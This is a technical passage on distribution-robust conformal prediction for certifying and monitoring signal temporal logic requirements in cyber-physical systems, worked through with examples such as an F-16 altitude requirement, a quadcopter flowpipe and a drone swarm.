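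A bound on the shift in scores does not bound the shift in trajectories, because two systems can have the same score distribution and very different trajectories. The F-16 example comes close to this. When the noise grows from 3 to 3.5 feet, the total variation between the distributions of a single height is 0.07, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.026. The noise is independent across all 106 heights, so these small differences accumulate. Between whole trajectories, the total variation is about 0.74 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 2.8. An observer with the complete record could usually tell which distribution a flight came from, even though the distribution of the robustness score at time 100 changes much less.

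In this example, Zhao and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.142$, which they estimated from the scores. This value bounds the shift of the scores but not that of the trajectories, so taking it as the difference between the two aircraft would underestimate that difference by a factor of five. The guarantee still holds because the correction uses only the score distributions.

### The F-16 example in numbers

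With $\delta=0.2$, $K=2000$ and a total variation budget of 0.142, the simulator coverage needed is $0.8+0.142=0.942$. The rank is

$$\tilde p = \lceil 2001\times 0.942\rceil = \lceil 1884.942\rceil = 1885.$$

The ordinary method uses the 1601st smallest score, which leaves 399 calibration flights with larger scores. The robust quantile leaves 115.

The published chain gives the same rank. The inner level is $1.0005\times 0.942 = 0.942471$. Applying $g$ subtracts 0.142 and gives $1-\delta_n = 0.800471$. Applying $g^{-1}$ adds 0.142 back, which returns the level to 0.942471, and $2000\times 0.942471 = 1884.942$ rounds up to 1885. Without the finite-sample correction, the rank would be 1884 and the guaranteed coverage would be 0.7995.

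The worst permitted shift for this threshold makes every flight scoring below it 0.85 times as likely as in the simulator and every flight scoring above it 3.4 times as likely, so 20% of deployed flights exceed a score that only 5.8% of simulated flights exceed. Wider noise instead raises the probability of large scores gradually, and the largest scores gain most.

For the level path in the earlier coverage calculation, with five uncertain heights, the uncorrected bound of 5.1 feet covered only 69% of flights under the wider noise. The total variation between the two score distributions is about 0.12, so a budget of 0.142 is large enough. The correction uses the 94.2% quantile under 3 feet of noise, which raises the bound to 6.8 feet. Under the wider noise, this bound covers 88% of flights, which is above the target because the shift is milder than the worst one the budget allows.

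An engineer who wants the guarantee to hold for almost every calibration set, and not just on average, can add the same margin as in the ordinary method. With $K=2000$, a margin of 0.034 makes the guarantee hold for 99% of calibration sets. This raises the level to 0.976 and the rank to 1953, which leaves only 47 flights above the threshold.

Suppose now that the budget on the scores is a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.05. The needed level is the largest $\beta$ above 0.8 for which

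$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{\beta} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1-\beta}\ \leq\ 0.05.$$

Bisection on the interval from 0.8 to 1 starts at $\beta=0.9$, where the left side is 0.044. This is within the budget, so the solution is larger. The left side is too large at 0.95 (0.140), 0.925 (0.080) and 0.9125 (0.060), and further halving converges to 0.9048. The rank is $\lceil 2001\times 0.9048\rceil = 1811$, which is 210 above the uncorrected rank of 1601.

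Converting the Kullback-Leibler bound to a total variation bound would also give a valid threshold, but a more conservative one. By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\epsilon$ implies a total variation of at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which is 0.158 here. The level would then be 0.958 and the rank 1918, which is 107 places higher in the list of scores than without the conversion. The threshold is higher because total variation doesn't penalize large ratios as the Kullback-Leibler divergence does.

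## Certifying a formula from simulator runs before deployment

An engineer with K complete simulator runs can test before the first real flight whether a formula will hold often enough. Each run gets the negative of its robustness as its score, $R^{(i)} = -\rho^\phi(X^{(i)},0)$. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues state the resulting guarantee for a system without shift. If the robust quantile $\tilde C$ replaces the ordinary one, the guarantee

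$$\text{Prob}\big(\rho^\phi(X,0)\geq-\tilde C\big)\geq 1-\delta$$

holds for every deployment distribution within the shift budget, because robustness is a measurable function of the trajectory. A negative $\tilde C$ makes the lower bound on robustness positive, and the test then certifies the formula.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the version without shift on a cart-pole, where a neural network balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The formula requires the pole's angle to stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of its origin at every step up to step 228. They set $\delta = 0.05$ and repeated the experiment 500 times with 500 calibration runs each. The bound $C$ held in 95.2% of repetitions and averaged −0.113, so a new simulator run keeps the angle within 0.087 with probability of about 0.95. But the simulator omits the friction that a real cart has.

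### Counting violating runs

The sign of $\tilde C$ depends only on how many runs violate the formula. Take $K = 1000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a total variation budget of 0.03. The simulator coverage needed is 0.98, and the rank is $\lceil 1001\times 0.98\rceil = 981$. The 981st smallest score is negative exactly when at most 19 runs have a score of zero or more, so the test passes with at most 19 violating runs. (Runs with zero robustness count as violations here.) Without a shift the rank is 951, and the test allows 49. In general, with $v$ violating runs and total variation, the test passes when

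$$v+1\leq (K+1)(\delta-\epsilon).$$

The runs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that an engineer can get them by querying a simulator repeatedly with the same distribution over its parameters. Runs from a tool that searches for failures don't qualify, and neither do runs already used to tune the controller.

The same calculation works backwards. Given $v$ violations, the smallest $\delta$ at which the test would pass is

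$$1-g\!\left(\frac{K-v}{K+1}\right),$$

which for total variation equals $(v+1)/(K+1)+\epsilon$. This turns a violation rate in the simulator into a worst-case rate in deployment. The table compares two budgets. The Kullback-Leibler budget of 0.0018 is the one for which Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation of at most 0.03.

| Violations in 1000 runs | No shift | Total variation 0.03 | Kullback-Leibler 0.0018 |
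|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 19 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 49 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 6.4% |

Under total variation, the worst-case failure rate is 3.1% even if every simulator run satisfies the formula. No number of extra runs can bring it below 3%, because a permitted shift could send 3% of flights into a failure that the simulator never produces. Such a shift has a large Kullback-Leibler divergence, so under a Kullback-Leibler budget, a set of runs with no failures lowers the worst-case rate much further.

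The engineer could get the same pass or fail result by only counting violations, scoring each satisfying run −1 and each violating run 0. Lindemann and colleagues describe this scoring as a link to statistical model checking, an older family of methods that estimate the probability of satisfaction by sampling. The robustness score adds a margin, so if the 981st smallest score is −4 for the F-16, the certificate also covers a clearance of at least 4 feet.

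The rates in the table are estimates, not yet guarantees, because the conformal theorem requires $\delta$ to be fixed before anyone sees the scores, and here $\delta$ depends on them. If the simulator's true violation rate is $q$, then $(v+1)/(K+1)$ averages slightly more than $q$ over many calibration sets, but it can easily fall below $q$ in any one set of 1000 runs.

### A guarantee for the runs in hand

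Even with $\delta$ fixed in advance, the averaged guarantee bounds only the probability that the test passes and the next flight then violates the formula, not the violation rate of a system that has passed.

Suppose a system violates the formula with probability 2% in each simulator run and the shift adds the full 3 percentage points, which puts the system exactly at the 5% limit. The number of violations in 1000 runs follows a binomial distribution with mean 20, and it is 19 or fewer with probability 0.47. A system slightly over the limit therefore passes almost half the time. An engineer who repeats a failed test with new runs and changes nothing else passes within five attempts with probability about 0.96.

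The Beta distribution of coverage gives the same number. For rank 981, the simulator coverage $B$ has a mean of 0.980 and a standard deviation of 0.0044, and it falls below 0.98 in 47% of calibration sets. Under total variation, the lower bound $g(B)$ that Cauchois and colleagues proved for deployment coverage is $B-0.03$, so the guaranteed coverage is below the promised 0.95 for nearly half of calibration sets.

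The remedy is to bound the simulator's violation rate with high confidence first, and to apply $g$ afterwards. Choose a probability $\beta$ of drawing a misleading calibration set, and let $\bar q$ be the violation rate at which $v$ or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly $\beta$:

$$\text{Prob}\big(\text{Bin}(K,\bar q)\leq v\big)=\beta.$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$ over the calibration set, the simulator's true violation rate is at most the Clopper-Pearson bound $\bar q$, and the deployment rate is at most $1-g(1-\bar q)$ for every shift within the budget. For 9 violations in 1000 runs and $\beta = 0.01$, $\bar q$ is 1.87%. The worst-case deployment rate is 4.9% under the total variation budget and 2.7% under the Kullback-Leibler budget. With 10 violations, the total variation figure would be just over 5%, so the stricter test allows 9 violating runs, while the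 averaged test allows 19. A system whose worst-case deployment rate is exactly 5% passes the stricter test with probability 0.005.

The closed-form margins are too crude for this example. With 1000 runs, the correction $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$ is 0.048, but the needed coverage of 0.98 leaves room for only 0.02. A second correction in the survey, meant for small failure probabilities, is 0.023. Both are too large, so both give an infinite bound. The binomial calculation needs only 228 runs if none of them violates the formula.

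The stricter test fails many good systems. A system with a true simulator violation rate of 1% is well within the limit and almost always passes the 19-run test, but it passes the 9-run test only 46% of the time. A larger sample helps, because with 10,000 runs, the test can allow about 167 violations, and the same system passes practically every time.

### A set that contains the whole trajectory

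This procedure certifies one formula, which the engineer has to write down before looking at the calibration runs. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) compute a flowpipe, a set that contains the entire deployed trajectory with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the system has $n$ state variables and runs for $H$ steps, a trajectory consists of $nH$ numbers after the starting state.

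The first step is to train a surrogate model, a neural network $F$ that takes the starting state $s_0$ and returns all $nH$ numbers at once. If it instead predicted one step at a time from its own output, errors would accumulate over the horizon. Training also penalises the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, because a large constant makes the prediction sets too wide to be useful.

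Next, a verification tool for neural networks computes a set $\bar{\mathcal{X}}$ that contains the surrogate's output for every possible starting state. This step uses no sampling or probability. The tool has an exact mode, which is slow, and an approximate mode, which is faster but returns a larger set.

The surrogate is wrong by some amount on every run, and conformal prediction measures by how much. For each fresh simulator run, let $E_j$ be the absolute difference between component $j$ of the true trajectory and its prediction. The score is the largest scaled error,

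$$R=\max_{j}\ \alpha_j E_j,$$

with positive scaling factors $\alpha_j$ that don't depend on the calibration runs. The robust quantile $\tilde C$ of these scores bounds the score of a deployed trajectory with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since a maximum is at most $\tilde C$ exactly when each of its terms is, all the inequalities $E_j\leq\tilde C/\alpha_j$ hold together with that probability.

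Finally, they widen $\bar{\mathcal{X}}$ by $\tilde C/\alpha_j$ in both directions along each coordinate $j$. The starting state lies in the set the tool considered, so the prediction lies in $\bar{\mathcal{X}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true trajectory differs from the prediction by no more than the widening, so it lies in the widened set.

The scaling factors normalise the errors, because errors are usually larger late in the horizon and a position error in metres is not comparable to an angle error in radians. If typical errors were 1 in one component and 10 in another, taking the maximum without scaling would widen the set by about 10 in both.

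Hashemi and colleagues give a rank for total variation that applies the finite-sample correction twice. In the example with 1000 runs, this selects the 982nd score instead of the 981st, which is harmless but slightly stricter.

They also assume that the starting states have the same distribution in the simulator and deployment, so the shift can only come from the noise and the dynamics. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) addresses changes in the starting states or the controller. It estimates a model of the system and calibrates the model's error, so a new starting distribution or controller affects the score only through that error.

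### One score for the whole horizon

An earlier method by the same group computed a separate conformal bound for each component and combined them with a union bound, under which the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. To keep this sum at $\delta$ over $H$ steps, each step may fail with probability at most $\delta/H$.

With no distribution shift, the earlier method would need at least 24 million calibration runs for a quadcopter with 12 state variables, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.0001$. The single score needs 9,999, and Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000.

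Under distribution shift, splitting $\delta$ across steps can fail outright. If the shift is at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, the bound for each of $H$ steps needs simulator coverage $1-\delta/H+\epsilon$, which is below 1 only if $\epsilon<\delta/H$. For $\delta=0.2$ and 100 steps, $\epsilon$ would have to be under 0.002. With a separate bound for each of the quadcopter's 1200 components, it would have to be under 0.00017. The single score only requires $\epsilon<\delta=0.2$.

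A shift with total variation $\epsilon$ can raise the probability of any one event by at most $\epsilon$. "Some step exceeds its bound" is a single event, so its probability rises by at most $\epsilon$. Correcting each of the $H$ steps separately would add $\epsilon$ per step, or $H\epsilon$ in total.

An engineer could also repair the split by applying the union bound inside the simulator and adding $\epsilon$ only once at the end. The budget then only has to satisfy $\epsilon<\delta$ again, but the split still needs as many simulator runs as before. With $\delta = 0.2$, $\epsilon = 0.15$ and 1200 components, each component may fail in the simulator with probability at most 0.05/1200, which requires 23,999 runs, compared with 19 for the single score.

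Under the Kullback-Leibler divergence, each step can in principle still be corrected separately, but with $\delta = 0.05$, 100 steps and a divergence budget of 0.0018, each step may fail in only about 5 of every million simulator runs. A finite bound then requires roughly 200,000 runs, compared with 26 for the single score.

### Training for the quantile

Only the robust quantile of the score determines how far the set has to widen. The usual training loss, the mean squared error, rewards accuracy on average and can leave a few runs with very large errors. Hashemi and colleagues instead train the network's weights together with the scaling factors $\alpha_j$ and a number $q$ that tracks the quantile. Let $\gamma$ be the simulator coverage needed after the correction for shift. One part of their loss is

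$$L_1=\sum_i \gamma\max(R_i-q,\,0)+(1-\gamma)\max(q-R_i,\,0).$$

A training run with a score above $q$ costs $\gamma$ per unit of distance, and one below costs $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ the first is 19 times as expensive, and the sum is smallest when 95% of the scores lie below $q$. The other part is

$$L_2=q\sum_j \frac{1}{\alpha_j},$$

the total widening over all components. The full loss is $cL_1+L_2$, with a large constant $c$ that holds $q$ close to the quantile. If the second part were just $q$, training could set every $\alpha_j$ to zero, which makes all scores zero and the set infinitely wide.

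The method then adjusts the factors $1/\alpha_j$ using a further set of runs. In each run, it divides each component's error by the score of the whole run, and it sets the component's new factor to the largest of these ratios over the set. A component that produced the maximum in at least one run keeps its factor. The bounds on all other components get tighter, and the scores in this set don't change.

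The quantile-trained surrogate gave a tighter flowpipe than one trained on mean squared error in a test on a two-variable periodic system over 50 steps, without distribution shift and with a 95% target. The surrogate trained on mean squared error got its scaling factors from the largest training errors instead of learning them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Three tests under shift

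To test the correction, Hashemi and colleagues fixed a total variation budget and increased the simulator's noise until the total variation between the two score distributions, estimated from 300,000 trajectories, came close to that budget. The first two tests use the quadcopter, which hovers under a neural network controller for 5 seconds. The deployed noise has 1.8 times the variance of the simulated noise in the first test and 2.2 times in the second. The third test uses a time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, an unstable system with two variables, over 50 steps. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in simulation and 0.138 in deployment. Each test uses 10,000 calibration runs.

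| Measure | Quadcopter, smaller shift | Quadcopter, larger shift | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Estimated shift | 0.1445 | 0.2395 | 0.2085 |
| Target coverage | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Score coverage, ordinary | 70.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
| Score coverage, robust | 88.6% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Set coverage, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Set coverage, robust | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |

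The ordinary conformal bound on the score missed its target in all three tests, and the robust bound met it. But for the quadcopter, the flowpipe contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the robust correction, because the approximate verification mode and the widening step had already made the set so large that the shift didn't matter. These results support the robust bound on the score, but they give little evidence about whether the flowpipe needed the correction.

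The oscillator is the better test. Its starting states fill a square with sides of only 0.005, and the tool could use its exact mode, so the set has little slack. Without the correction, coverage fell about 20 points short of the target. The loss in score coverage was about as large as the estimated total variation, so this shift was nearly the worst possible for the uncorrected threshold.

Almost all of the computing time goes to training, which took 112 minutes for the shifted quadcopter tests. The verification tool took about 149 seconds, and the conformal step half a second.

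Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, trace the excess size to two design choices. The first is using one large network for the whole trajectory, which is too big for the exact verification mode. They instead train a separate small network for each stretch of time, each starting from $s_0$. The second is the widening, which treats errors in different components as unrelated. A gust that pushes a drone sideways causes similar errors at neighbouring steps, but a box with sides parallel to the axes must include combinations of errors that never occur together. They therefore use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the errors vary most, and build the error bound along those directions. They applied the method to the 12-variable quadcopter and to a powertrain model with 27 variables.

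### From a set to a formula

A set that contains the whole trajectory is enough to check an STL formula $\phi$, although Hashemi and colleagues don't check one. If every trajectory in the set satisfies $\phi$, the deployed system satisfies $\phi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

We can compute a lower bound on robustness over all trajectories in the set from the structure of the formula. For each predicate and each time, we take the smallest value of the predicate function over the states that the set allows at that time. We then combine these values by the usual robustness rules, with the maximum for "or". The survey gives this recursion for monitors, where it applies to the part of the trajectory that is still in the future. The formula must first be rewritten without negations, using "or", "eventually" and "always", because a lower bound on $\neg\phi$ would require an upper bound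 on $\phi$.

For the F-16 requirement, the recursion returns the lowest height in the flowpipe minus 60 feet. A positive result certifies the formula. The recursion adds no conservatism here because the minimum over times and the minimum over trajectories can be taken in either order.

If a formula contains "eventually" or "or", the test can fail even when every trajectory in the set satisfies the formula. Suppose the formula requires a height of at least 70 feet at time 1 or time 2, and the set contains two trajectories, one with heights 72 and 68 and the other with 68 and 72. Both satisfy the formula by 2 feet, but the lowest height at each time is 68, so the recursion returns −2 and the test fails. The same happens when half of a drone's possible paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The engineer can split the set into parts and check each separately, or go back to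 the negative robustness of complete runs, which never has this problem.

A failed check doesn't mean that the system violates the formula, because the set usually contains trajectories the system can't produce. Even after a successful check, up to $\delta$ of the trajectories can fall outside the set. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that a conformal set can contain the next trajectory with the required probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states. The system may therefore still be able to enter a region outside the flowpipe, though it rarely will.

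One flowpipe can certify any number of formulas, which is its main advantage over the direct score. All the conclusions follow from the trajectory lying in the set, so they hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, even for formulas written after calibration. With the direct score, if an engineer issues ten separate certificates at $\delta = 0.05$, the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 0.5. The engineer can avoid this by joining the ten formulas into one conjunction before calibration and scoring that.

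## Bounding the robustness of a whole formula at runtime

A certificate issued before deployment gives every flight the same bound. During a flight, the engineer knows part of the trajectory, and at time 100 the F-16 requirement depends on only five unknown heights. A system that satisfies its formula in 99% of flights still violates it in 1%, and a runtime monitor tries to recognise those flights before they end. Lindemann and colleagues wrote the basic algorithm for systems without distribution shift and called it the direct method, because it bounds the robustness of the whole formula without first bounding the individual states. Zhao and colleagues kept its score and replaced the ordinary quantile with the robust one. Their 2025 paper restates the algorithm under the name "accurate".

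### The direct algorithm

The engineer first fixes the formula $\phi$, the failure probability $\delta$, the budget $\epsilon$, the time $\tau_0$ from which the formula applies, and the time $t$ at which the monitor runs. By time $t$ the monitor has observed the states $X_{\text{obs}} = (X_0,\ldots,X_t)$. The formula concerns the whole flight if $\tau_0 = 0$, and only what comes next, such as the height over the next 200 steps, if $\tau_0 = t$. It depends on states up to time $\tau_0 + L^\phi$, so the monitor must forecast $H = \tau_0 + L^\phi - t$ states.

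Three steps take place before deployment:

1. Train a predictor on simulator runs that are not in the calibration set. Given the states up to time $t$, it returns forecasts of the next $H$ states.
2. For each calibration run $X^{(i)}$, give the predictor only the states up to time $t$. Join these states and the forecasts into a predicted trajectory $\hat X^{(i)}$. The score $R^{(i)}$ is the robustness of $\hat X^{(i)}$ minus the robustness of the true run $X^{(i)}$, both for $\phi$ at time $\tau_0$.
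3. Take the robust quantile $\tilde C$ of the $K$ scores.

A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic, and a negative score means that it was too pessimistic. At runtime, the monitor forecasts the rest of the deployed trajectory, computes the robustness of the predicted trajectory $\hat X$, and subtracts the robust quantile:

$$\rho^* = \rho^\phi(\hat X,\tau_0) - \tilde C.$$

If $\rho^*$ is positive, the verdict is "safe". Otherwise it is inconclusive.

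Suppose the F-16's lowest height up to time 100 is 72 feet, and the predictor forecasts 70 feet at each of the next five steps. The predicted robustness is $\min(12, 10) = 10$. For a level path with five uncertain heights, the robust quantile was 6.8 feet, so $\rho^* = 3.2$ and the verdict is "safe". If the aircraft then dips to 64 feet, its true robustness is 4 and the bound holds. If it dips to 62 feet, the true robustness is 2 and the bound fails, even though the aircraft still meets the requirement.

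If the forecast were 66 feet instead of 70, the ordinary quantile of 5.1 feet would give a bound of 0.9 and the verdict "safe". The robust quantile would give −0.8, which is inconclusive. The engineer therefore gets fewer "safe" verdicts with the correction.

The pre-deployment certificate is the special case of this algorithm in which the predictor ignores its input and always returns the same trajectory. If that trajectory has robustness $c$, the scores are $c - \rho^\phi(X^{(i)},\tau_0)$, the constant $c$ cancels in $\rho^*$, and the bound is the same for every flight. At the other extreme, once the monitor has observed every state that affects the formula's robustness, the predicted and true robustness are equal and all scores are zero.

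Because an inconclusive verdict does not imply a violation, an engineer who wants an alarm can run the same algorithm on $\neg\phi$. Negation flips the sign of every robustness value, so the score becomes the true robustness minus the predicted one. An engineer who needs both verdicts can use the absolute difference as the score. The true robustness then lies within $\tilde C$ of the predicted value with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the engineer has to make only one correction.

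The engineer computes separate scores and a separate $\tilde C$ for each monitoring time $t$ offline. Online, the monitor makes one forecast, evaluates the formula once and subtracts the stored $\tilde C$. For five drones and 500 calibration runs, Zhao and colleagues measured 22.6 seconds for calibration and 0.045 seconds per test run, excluding forecasting time.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the calibration runs are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}_0$, the predictor comes from separate data, the formula is bounded, and $D_f(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_0)\leq\epsilon$. For a time $t$ and a failure probability $\delta$ fixed in advance, a deployed trajectory $X$ then satisfies

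$$\text{Prob}\big(\rho^\phi(X,\tau_0)\geq\rho^\phi(\hat X,\tau_0)-\tilde C\big)\geq 1-\delta.$$

The trained predictor is a fixed function of the first $t+1$ states of $X$, so $\hat X$ is a function of $X$. The score $R(X) = \rho^\phi(\hat X,\tau_0)-\rho^\phi(X,\tau_0)$ is therefore a measurable function of the trajectory. By the data processing inequality, the f-divergence between the deployment and simulator distributions of $R(X)$ is at most $\epsilon$. The robust quantile $\tilde C$ then satisfies $\text{Prob}(R(X)\leq\tilde C)\geq 1-\delta$, and rearranging $R(X)\leq\tilde C$ proves the theorem.

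The monitor can't compute $R(X)$ during the flight because the score depends on the future, but the proof requires only that the score exist. A network trained on simulated flights will often forecast deployed flights less accurately. The engineer needs no extra allowance for this, because less accurate forecasts affect the guarantee only by changing the score's distribution, and the budget already limits that change.

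### What a "safe" verdict means

Lindemann and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, summarise the result by saying that if the bound is positive, the system satisfies $\phi$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Lindemann and colleagues point out in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, so they cover all flights, including those with an inconclusive verdict. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that, when $\delta = 0.2$, at least 80% of the flights with the verdict "safe" satisfy the formula.

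What the theorem does imply is a bound on a joint probability. If a flight gets the verdict "safe" and then violates the formula, its true robustness is at most zero while $\rho^*$ is positive, so the bound has failed. Hence

$$\text{Prob}(\text{verdict "safe" and } \phi \text{ violated})\leq\delta.$$

The error rate among "safe" verdicts is this probability divided by the probability of a "safe" verdict, so it can be far above $\delta$ when "safe" verdicts are rare. The following invented system has $\delta = 0.2$, $K = 2000$ and a total variation budget of 0.142, as in the F-16 example.

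| Forecast robustness | True robustness | Score | Share of simulated flights | Share of deployed flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 85% | 71% |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | −5 | 10 | 4% | 18% |

The robust quantile $\tilde C$ is the 1885th smallest of the 2000 calibration scores, so 115 scores rank above it. About 80 calibration flights have a score of 10 and about 200 have a score of 2, so $\tilde C = 2$. Flights with a forecast robustness of 1 get the bound −1 and an inconclusive verdict, and flights with a forecast robustness of 5 get the bound 3 and the verdict "safe".

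In the simulator, 5% of flights get the verdict "safe", and four out of five of these violate the formula, compared with about one in ten flights with an inconclusive verdict. In deployment, the total variation distance from the simulator is 0.14, which is within the budget, and 18 of every 19 flights with a "safe" verdict violate the formula. The theorem still holds, because only 18% of all deployed flights get a "safe" verdict and violate the formula.

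A real predictor would rarely be so misleading, but the theorem covers any predictor. The error rate among "safe" verdicts is always at most $\delta/\text{Prob}(\text{"safe"})$. An engineer can easily estimate $\text{Prob}(\text{"safe"})$ in deployment by counting verdicts, without knowing how the flights ended. If $\delta = 0.05$ and 90% of flights get a "safe" verdict, at most 5.6% of those verdicts are wrong. The limit rises to 50% if only 10% of flights get one.

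Lindemann and colleagues checked in each of 100 test runs whether a "safe" verdict implied that the run satisfied the formula. This held in all 100 runs for the F-16 and in 98 to 100 runs for the self-driving car. Runs with an inconclusive verdict count as successes, so the check measures the joint probability of a "safe" verdict and a violation. Two failures in 100 runs mean that 2% of "safe" verdicts were wrong if every run got that verdict, but 20% if only ten did. A bound can also fail without producing a wrong verdict. For one car controller the bound failed in 8 runs, but only 2 runs were both "safe" and in violation.

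They also suggest searching for the smallest $\delta$ at which the verdict is still "safe". For total variation it is $(v+1)/(K+1)+\epsilon$, as in the test before deployment, except that $v$ now counts the calibration scores that are at least as large as the predicted robustness. In the F-16 example, 12 such scores give a value of 0.149. For any $\delta$ fixed in advance, the probability that a flight violates the formula and also gets a value of at most $\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The value is not the probability that the current flight will violate the formula and should not be displayed as such.

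### A given prefix, and all times at once

The prefix of a trajectory is the states observed up to time $t$. The theorem's guarantee is an average over both prefixes and futures. In the table above, the bound holds for 96% of simulated flights but for only 20% of those with a forecast robustness of 5, and the monitor can identify those flights from the prefix alone.

The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes a theorem that rules out a complete fix. Without assumptions on the distribution, no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual input. With real-valued states, the calibration set practically never contains a flight with the same prefix as the current one, so it provides no direct evidence about what follows that prefix.

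Without a shift, an engineer could sort the prefixes into groups and calibrate on each group separately. A shift makes this harder, because the budget $\epsilon$ limits the change across all flights, and all of that change may fall on one group. If a group makes up a fraction $a$ of flights in both distributions, the total variation within the group can be as large as $\min(\epsilon/a, 1)$. For a budget of 0.142, a group containing half of the flights could shift by 0.284, which exceeds $\delta = 0.2$, so the group would have no finite bound. Only groups with more than 71% of the flights would have a finite bound.

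The theorem also holds for only one time $t$, which the engineer chooses in advance. A monitor that runs at every step from 0 to 104 produces 105 bounds. Each may fail with probability 0.2, and the probability that at least one fails can be much higher. A flight that will violate the formula also has 105 chances to be declared safe. If the engineer acts on the first "safe" verdict, $t$ depends on the data and the theorem no longer applies.

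One score for the whole flight solves this, as it did for the flowpipe. Let $\hat X_t$ be the predicted trajectory at time $t$, and let $\alpha_t$ be a positive scaling factor computed from separate runs. The score is

$$R = \max_t\ \frac{\rho^\phi(\hat X_t,\tau_0)-\rho^\phi(X,\tau_0)}{\alpha_t}.$$

It is again a function of the trajectory, so the same proof applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robustness is at least $\rho^\phi(\hat X_t,\tau_0)-\alpha_t\tilde C$ simultaneously at all times. The budget enters only once, but the bound is looser at most individual times.

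Recent work on monitors treats calibration at a random time and calibration over a whole episode as separate guarantees. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for each. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes a time-varying alarm threshold for robot policies and bounds the probability of a false alarm anywhere in a successful run. This bound requires exchangeable runs, so it doesn't cover distribution shift, and it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) bounds false alarms over time for monitors of barrier certificates, which are functions used to prove that a system stays out of unsafe states.

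In the case study *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the monitor computes the lowest robustness over all trajectories within conformal bounds around the forecast, and a negative value triggers a safety override. The override changes the rest of the trajectory, so if the calibration runs contained no overrides, the bound describes what would have happened without one. To get a guarantee for the system with its override, the engineer has to calibrate on runs that include overrides or choose a budget large enough to cover the difference.

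### A bound that depends on the prefix

The direct algorithm subtracts the same $\tilde C$ whether the flight so far has been calm or turbulent. Zhao and colleagues describe a locally adaptive version. It uses a second predictor $\omega$, which estimates from the prefix how large the absolute score will be and always returns a positive number. The new score and the new bound are

$$R_{\text{adapt}}^{(i)} = \frac{R^{(i)}}{\omega(X_{\text{obs}}^{(i)})},\qquad \rho^* = \rho^\phi(\hat X,\tau_0)-\tilde C\,\omega(X_{\text{obs}}),$$

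where $\tilde C$ is now the robust quantile of the adaptive scores. If $\omega$ comes from separate data, the adaptive score is still a fixed function of the trajectory. The theorem and the budget therefore carry over unchanged.

Suppose scores are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 foot on the half of flights that are calm and 5 feet on the half that are turbulent. At the simulator coverage of 94.2% from the F-16 example, the fixed bound subtracts 6.0 feet from every forecast. It covers nearly all calm flights but only 88% of turbulent ones. If $\omega$ estimates the spread correctly, the adaptive bound subtracts 1.6 feet on calm flights and 7.9 feet on turbulent ones, and covers 94.2% of each. With the adaptive bound, a calm flight with a forecast robustness of 4 feet gets the verdict "safe" instead of an inconclusive one.

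The adaptive score also removes the misleading verdicts from the earlier table. In that table, the average absolute score is 2 for flights with a forecast robustness of 1, and 8 for flights with a forecast robustness of 5. Dividing each score by the average for its forecast robustness gives −1, 1, 0 and 1.25, and the robust quantile is 1. The bound for a forecast robustness of 5 is then $5 - 1 \cdot 8 = -3$, so these flights no longer get the verdict "safe".

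The remedy is only partial. The violating flights have a true robustness of −5, so even the bound of −3 fails for them, and coverage among flights with that forecast is still 20%. The guarantee holds only on average over prefixes, and how evenly it holds across them depends on $\omega$. If $\omega$ was trained on simulated flights, it may badly underestimate the error after a prefix that the simulator rarely produces. Zhao and colleagues mention the adaptive score only in a remark and used the fixed bound in their experiments.

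### Three experiments

The F-16 and robot arm experiments come from the 2023 paper and the drone experiment from the 2025 paper. In all three, Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, on simulator runs and set $\delta = 0.2$. In each of 50 repetitions, they drew a calibration set from the design distribution and test runs from the deployment distribution, then counted how often the true robustness was at least $\rho^*$. This tests the theorem, not the error rate of "safe" verdicts. All budgets are for total variation and come from estimates of the design and deployment score distributions.

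| | F-16 | Robot arm | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design distribution | noise of 3 feet | box coordinates from 0.4 to 0.6 | speed 6 |
| Deployment distribution | noise of 3.5 feet | box coordinates from 0.41 to 0.61 | speed 5.9 |
| Monitoring time $t$ | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| Steps to forecast $H$ | 5 | 516 | 70 |
| Training runs | 500 | 192 | 200 |
| Calibration runs $K$ | 2000 | 1500 | 500 |
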